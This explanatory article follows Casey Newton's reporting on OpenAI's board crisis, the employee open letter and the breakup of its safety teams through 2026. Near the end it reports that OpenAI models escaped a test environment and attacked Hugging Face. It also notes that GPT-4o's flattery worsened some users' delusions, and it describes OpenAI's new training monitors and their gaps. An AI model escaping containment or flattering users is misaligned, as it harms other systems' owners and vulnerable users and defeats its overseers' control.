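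Toner explained part of the secrecy in the podcast interview. She said the directors told almost nobody except their lawyers before the vote because they expected Altman to do everything in his power to undermine them if he learned of their plans. That cannot explain the secrecy in the six months after they fired him. However, a law firm was investigating the affair until March, and people in the middle of an investigation seldom give interviews about it.

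### The open letter of 4 June

Four days after the episode, eleven current and former OpenAI employees and two people from Google DeepMind published an open letter about being unable to speak. They argued that governments did not yet oversee AI companies effectively, so employees had to be able to raise the alarm. As The Verge summarised it, the letter called on companies not to create or enforce nondisparagement clauses and not to retaliate against whistleblowers. It also called on them to set up a verifiably anonymous way to report problems and to let current and former staff take their concerns to the public. Geoffrey Hinton, an AI pioneer who had left Google the year before, endorsed the letter.

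Roose broke the story in the Times, and Newton wrote about it the same day in Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* (2024). The article begins with a pattern he had watched at Meta, Google and Twitter. A company worried about the harm its products may do hires idealistic people to build safeguards, and for a while it prioritises their work. Then executives lose interest, commercial pressure grows, and the team's funding shrinks. Some members go public. The company dissolves the team in a reorganisation and announces that the team's work is now everybody's responsibility.

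His examples were Frances Haugen, the former Facebook employee who leaked internal research in 2021, and Timnit Gebru, whom Google fired from its AI ethics team. He admitted that Gebru's story was slightly different. OpenAI's treatment of the Superalignment team closely matches the middle of the pattern, but the final events happened in a different order. The company dissolved the team as its leaders left, before the open letter. Newton chose cases that had ended badly enough to become famous and did not look for safety teams that had kept their funding, so his pattern shows how these efforts fail but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

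The letter lacked the kind of evidence Haugen had provided. She had brought out thousands of pages of Facebook's own research, and readers could check her claims against it. Newton warned that anyone hoping for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former researcher in OpenAI's governance division and one of the letter's organisers, told Roose that the company was "recklessly racing" to be first to AGI. His only specific complaint in the article was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a new version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing. Newton reported that Microsoft denied this.

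Microsoft later retracted that denial and acknowledged to the Times that Bing had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India without prior review by the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Newton could not have known this on 4 June, but the one charge specific enough to check was largely right, and the denial that had made it look weak was wrong. The incident was small, and nobody has shown that it hurt anyone, but it suggests that a charge can seem weak because the person making it knows only part of the story.

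Newton thought the letter offered "one possible explanation" for the lack of detail: the signatories had promised to keep quiet as a condition of working at OpenAI. But people with nothing alarming to reveal would have sounded much the same. Newton expected the letter to work as a Rorschach test, with believers in existential risk seeing evidence that insiders shared their fears and sceptics seeing another unsupported warning.

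Newton leaned towards the sceptics in complaining that people who sign such letters fail to connect their worries to particular products and decisions, and say little about what safe development would look like. The agreements excuse only the first failing, because a former employee can describe how a careful company would behave without using confidential information. Newton's counterexample was a 165-page paper published the same day by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked on the Superalignment team. It described how AI could progress from GPT-4 to superintelligence, and the dangers along the way. Newton thought its hypotheses were as untestable as ever, but he preferred it to the letter and came away convinced that AI companies should prioritise alignment research.

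OpenAI had reportedly fired Aschenbrenner in April for leaking, but he gave a different account, which Zvi relates in *OpenAI #8*. Aschenbrenner said that after a major security incident he sent the board a memo about the risk of espionage, particularly by China, and human resources gave him an official warning for it. He said that before firing him, the company questioned him about the team's loyalty and about what he had done while the board was trying to remove Altman. This is only his side of the dispute. If his account is accurate, a ban on nondisparagement clauses would not have helped him, because he got into trouble for raising a concern inside the company. OpenAI pointed to a hotline for reporting concerns anonymously, but the signatories had asked for a process whose anonymity they could verify.

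Newton concluded that if people at AI companies "feel the weight of what is coming", a phrase he took from Aschenbrenner, they should be able to talk about what they see, "now, and in the open". This conclusion didn't depend on believing the employees' charges. If they had strong evidence, the public needed it, and if they had none, letting them speak would make that plain. Journalists obviously benefit from sources who talk, and Newton said openly that his job made him sympathetic to people who warn of problems that have not happened yet. That doesn't weaken his argument, but he did not address its main difficulty, which is that a right to warn needs a rule for distinguishing warnings from leaks. Companies have real secrets, and an AI company's may include techniques that would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

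### Whether Toner deserved the same allowance

Within a single week, Newton faulted Toner for her silence and suggested that contracts might excuse the employees' silence. There are good reasons to treat them differently. Toner had used the board's greatest power, and the public could reasonably expect her to explain why. The employees had made no such decision, and OpenAI could threaten them with the loss of millions of dollars, whereas its independent directors held no equity. Toner could also have made her most damaging point, that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, in one sentence without revealing anything about the technology.

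Newton gave none of these reasons. He relied on a supposed absolute right to tell the truth, but the employees had the same right, so his criticism of Toner would apply to them too. He could have kept both opinions if he had argued from her responsibility as a director. He would then have had to grant that her legal fears were a real obstacle to speaking, as he did four days later for people with far less power. Newton observed in the June column that most employees had wanted Altman back partly because their shares would be worth millions at a conventional startup, and those shares later gave them a reason not to criticise him.

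### The man who did not sign

On 7 June, three days after finding Kokotajlo's charges thin, Newton and Roose had him on Hard Fork for one of his first public interviews. Justin Trudeau, then prime minister of Canada, was also a guest on the episode. According to the show notes, The New York Times' *A Conversation With Prime Minister Justin Trudeau of Canada* (2024), Kokotajlo "risked almost $2 million in equity" to warn of a reckless culture at OpenAI.

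Kokotajlo had left after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly around the time of AGI. He refused to sign the exit agreement and shared its details with Piper, so her story depended on someone turning down the money. His case also helps test Newton's explanation for why the charges had so little detail. He had never accepted the lifelong ban on criticism, and by the time he spoke to Roose, OpenAI had promised to lift it for nearly everyone else. Yet he offered Roose only one concrete incident. Either he knew of little else, or he was held back by the ordinary duty of confidentiality, which the company's reversal in May had left in place.

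Accounts differ on what his refusal cost him. Piper wrote in her first story that he "had to surrender" what would probably have become a huge sum. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, introducing him on its podcast the following year, said he had risked giving up millions. The later wording is safer because, although he had every reason to believe the money was gone when he refused, OpenAI promised within days of Piper's story that people who had not signed would keep their equity too.

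## Newton on OpenAI's safety teams and Altman's candour, late 2024 to 2026

In January 2025, seven months after the Kokotajlo interview, Newton's boyfriend, now his fiancé, started work as a software engineer at Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals and the company Leike had joined after leaving OpenAI. Anthropic stands to gain if customers, recruits or regulators lose confidence in OpenAI, so Newton's later writing about OpenAI's safety record could affect the interests of his fiancé's employer.

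He discloses this to readers in a notice at the top of any column mainly about Anthropic, its competitors or the AI industry, even if the column never mentions Anthropic. In Platformer's ethics policy, he adds that his partner found the job independently of him, shares no confidential information and is not a source. The notice was in place by June 2025, when it opened a column about Altman. Newton also made the disclosure aloud on Hard Fork, where it became familiar enough that a guest had it printed on a hat.

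Disclosing the connection lets readers allow for bias but doesn't remove it. Newton's earlier work is a better check on its influence. In November 2023 and again in May 2024, he accused OpenAI of drifting from its purpose, and there is no evidence that he had any tie to Anthropic at either time. The connection does not appear to explain where his doubts came from, but it could still have affected which stories he has pursued since and how readily he gives OpenAI the benefit of the doubt.

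### What the directors could have said

At the end of March 2025, The Wall Street Journal published an excerpt from *The Optimist*, a book about Altman by its reporter Keach Hagey. Newton responded in Platformer with *We finally know why Sam Altman was fired from OpenAI*. He asked readers to consider what would have changed if the directors had announced everything they knew on the day they fired Altman.

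The directors would have had a lot to announce. Toner had already described some of it in her interview, such as Altman's ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund, which he explained as a temporary arrangement for tax purposes, though it had lasted two years. Other details were more specific than anything she had said. Altman had claimed that a safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4, when it had approved only one. Top executives had complained about his leadership for months and given the directors dozens of examples, many backed by Slack screenshots. Altman had also lied to Sutskever to try to push Toner off the board.

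In the column, Newton wrote that Hagey had answered "once and for all" what the board meant by "consistently candid". He quoted Zvi's view that a board should fire anyone who lies to some directors about others to gain control, "pretty much no matter what". Newton still thought the directors had overplayed their hand and nearly destroyed the company.

Hagey's reporting gave Newton much better grounds for revisiting the board's charge than the Johansson affair had, because the misreported approvals and the lie to Sutskever fit the charge exactly.

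They also bear on whether safety played a part in Altman's firing. In *OpenAI 12 Battle of the Board Redux*, Zvi called the safety explanation a false narrative spread largely by Altman's allies. Newton had also written that people were wrong to blame safety. But when a chief executive misstates the results of a safety review, his candour is a safety issue.

That June, Newton and Roose interviewed Altman and Lightcap in front of nearly 700 people in San Francisco. The two executives walked on stage before the hosts had introduced them. Altman then asked whether they would discuss the Times' lawsuit against OpenAI, "where you sue us because you don't like user privacy". He later apologised for taking the joke too far, and Newton accepted. In Platformer's *Sam Altman upstages the critics*, Newton recalled that after the firing, people often said Altman told others what they wanted to hear and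 avoided confrontation. On stage, Altman was happy to confront his hosts. Newton concluded that Altman once had to follow the rules of a board with varied views on safety and now followed only his own. Altman's behaviour on stage is weak evidence for that conclusion, though the replacement of most of the old board supports it better.

### The interview with Farrow and Marantz

In April 2026 The New Yorker published "Can Sam Altman Be Trusted?", an investigation of more than 16,000 words by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. Newton and Roose interviewed both reporters for Hard Fork that week. StationLM's transcript of the episode, *Anthropic’s Cybersecurity Shock Wave* (2026), does not label the speakers, so only some of the hosts' remarks are clearly Newton's. He introduced the subject as a question that had come up "once or twice" on the show. Altman had told the reporters that he wore a grey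 sweater every day to avoid decision fatigue, then arrived at the next interview in a green one. Newton enjoyed this detail, though the reporters had not wanted to make too much of it.

The reporters' serious finding rested on an accumulation of allegations, with no single decisive example. Farrow said that even by Silicon Valley's standards, an extraordinary number of people who had dealt with Altman, some closely and for years, alleged that he lied repeatedly about matters large and small. The reporters thought the memos behind the 2023 firing made sense only when someone laid out all the incidents together, which helps explain why the board's one-sentence accusation persuaded so few people.

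They also discovered that the law firm OpenAI hired to review the firing never produced a written report. The public got a press release of about 800 words, and one of the two directors who had overseen the review told the reporters that a written report was not needed. One of the hosts called this his favourite detail in the article. The lack of a report weakens Taylor's reassurance in March 2024 that the old board's concerns had not involved product safety, because outsiders have no document to check it against.

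Farrow also provided the best available evidence on Newton's question of the previous year. He said several prominent investors, more interested in growth than in safety, now told him that they had given Altman the benefit of the doubt in 2023 because they had so little information, and that they might not have done so had they known the facts. That is easy to say in hindsight, and the employees' threat to leave did more than the investors to bring Altman back, so Newton may have been right to doubt that an earlier explanation would have kept him out. But if the directors had said that OpenAI's own top executives supplied much of the evidence, fewer employees might have signed the letter.

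One host said that everyone who investigated Altman came back with essentially the same story. The other objected that he knew thoughtful people who admired Altman, including some who did not work for him, though they tended to defend him in private.

Roose raised a more basic objection, without endorsing it: an honest executive could still release a disastrous AI system, and a manipulative one could release a safe system, so perhaps journalists should study the models instead of the people. Farrow answered that OpenAI's founders had thought it mattered who controlled the technology, and had set up a nonprofit partly for that reason. He thought the larger problem was the lack of outside rules that would still work if the person in charge could not be trusted. Without such rules, Altman's candour matters for safety because much of what the public knows about precautions inside OpenAI comes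 from the company.

Newton's connection to Anthropic was unusually relevant to this interview because the reporters had drawn on notes about Altman by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI executive who now runs Anthropic. They said they had tried to allow for rivals' motives, and they had rejected some material about Altman, including unsubstantiated claims being circulated by intermediaries for Elon Musk. The hosts had given their disclosures earlier in the episode.

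### A normal company

Newton returned to the conflict between safety and growth on 11 December 2025, OpenAI's tenth birthday. In Platformer's *OpenAI is a normal company now* (2025), he argued that the company had become "more worried about user churn than it is most days about catastrophe". Altman had just declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT, because its use had levelled off while Google's Gemini had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October.

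Newton's main example was GPT-4o, the model OpenAI had demonstrated in the week its safety leaders left. In 2025 it was so flattering that it worsened some users' delusions. OpenAI made it less sycophantic, people then used ChatGPT less, and the company spent months looking for ways to win back their attention without repeating the harm. Newton called these "science experiments on live human beings". He also cited Sora, an endless feed of AI-generated video, and a planned mode for sexually explicit conversation.

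Sutskever and Leike had worked on a different kind of safety. Their superalignment team was preparing for systems that did not yet exist, whereas a chatbot that flatters a lonely user causes harm now. The column is therefore good evidence that commercial pressure influenced OpenAI's products, but it contains little information about the company's research on controlling more advanced AI. Newton also reported facts that complicate his thesis. OpenAI had accepted lower engagement to fix GPT-4o, and it reported that its newest model responded better to prompts about suicide and self-harm. In 2026 it shut down Sora, though to concentrate on its core business.

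### The team that explained the mission

In February 2026, Newton broke the news in Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* that the company had moved the group's seven employees to other teams in the preceding weeks. Its leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist". Altman had announced Achiam's appointment to lead the team on 25 September 2024, the day Murati said she was leaving.

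Newton reported that OpenAI had created the mission alignment team to promote the company's stated mission. The team did not do alignment research, though its name can suggest otherwise. TechCrunch's *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* treated it as a technical group working on safe and trustworthy AI, and described its work using a job advertisement for alignment researchers, a separate group at OpenAI. Data Phoenix's *OpenAI names Josh Achiam its chief futurist* counted it as the second mission-focused team the company had dissolved, after the superalignment team.

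OpenAI's account agrees with Newton's. According to dev.ua's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with delivering the company's mission to the world*, a spokesperson described the team as a support unit that explained the company's purpose to employees and the public. OpenAI said its members would do similar work elsewhere and attributed the change to routine reorganisation at a fast-moving company. That explanation is believable for a team of seven.

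The scoop was accurate but is only limited evidence about safety, because closing the team did not take researchers away from the problem of controlling advanced AI. The closure does suggest that OpenAI no longer wanted a separate group to remind people what the company was for, which fits Newton's December column. Achiam had left OpenAI by August.

Miles Brundage, who led a group advising on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for AGI, resigned in late 2024, and the company disbanded the group and moved its work to other teams. This more closely resembled what happened to the superalignment team, but it had received less attention. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, Brundage wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready, and he thought OpenAI's leaders would mostly agree.

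### The preparedness dispute

The most consequential change came at the end of July 2026, when, according to the Financial Times, OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether new models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. Weeks earlier, OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

"We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026), adding that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement all reported to the head of safety, Saachi Jain. Both sides accepted that senior staff in existing teams now held responsibility for the separate risks, but they disagreed over whether this still amounted to a preparedness team. Leike, who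 now worked for a competitor, repeated to the Financial Times his 2024 charge that OpenAI was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products.

Newton appears not to have commented on the split. The change resembles the last stage of the pattern he described in June 2024, in which a company breaks up a safety team and makes the work everyone's responsibility. But TNW also gave a reasonable argument for it, which is that a central team's warnings can end up filed and ignored, while specialists who sit with the engineers may find it easier to get problems fixed. Outsiders, however, no longer have a clear answer to who can stop a dangerous model.

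### When OpenAI stopped training

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company cited the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities.

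OpenAI also tightened its rules for the work it resumed. It added controls to isolate higher-risk research from the internet, and it now applies its strictest security to any work involving Astra. It requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended. If monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the work.

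These decisions are the best evidence against Newton's 2024 claim that OpenAI was telling "a story about winning at all costs". A company with that attitude would not hold back its largest training run while rivals kept working. TNW's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down.

The new monitoring also adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used by whatever it monitors. The superalignment pledge was also for 20 percent, but the two figures are not comparable, because the monitoring figure applies only to the work being monitored, and that computing power is used to catch bad behaviour as it happens, not for research. Still, the company now has to use it to keep training, whereas its executives could refuse the superalignment team's requests.

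The timing supports Newton. OpenAI acted after its models had broken into another company's systems, and it admitted that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. Its three areas for improvement were monitoring, alignment and security, all of which Leike had named in May 2024 when he complained that the company was not preparing properly for its next generations of models.

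### From tedious to urgent

Newton himself had by then become much more worried about AI as the models improved. In June 2024 he had written in Platformer that the safety argument had "begun to feel a bit tedious", because the harms from language models had been more funny than terrifying. In Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* (May 2026), he described how officials who had mocked safety concerns were now considering government reviews of powerful models before release, and wrote that the concerns "were no mere hand-wringing".

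The officials had changed their minds because of Mythos, an Anthropic model that was very good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This made Anthropic, where Newton's fiancé worked, central to his argument, and he disclosed the connection at the start. He had evidence besides Anthropic's word. The White House opposed giving more companies access to Mythos on security grounds, and the National Security Agency was using it to look for weaknesses in Microsoft's products. Newton and Roose discussed the administration's change of heart the same month in the *Hard Fork* episode "A.I. Safety Is So Back".

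By September the warnings were coming from OpenAI's own leadership. Pachocki, who had succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who grasps the stakes, as quoted in Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Newton suggested that people should perhaps listen to the industry's pleas for a slowdown. He wrote that month that the leading labs "make for lousy messengers on AI safety", but he thought it would be foolish to ignore them.
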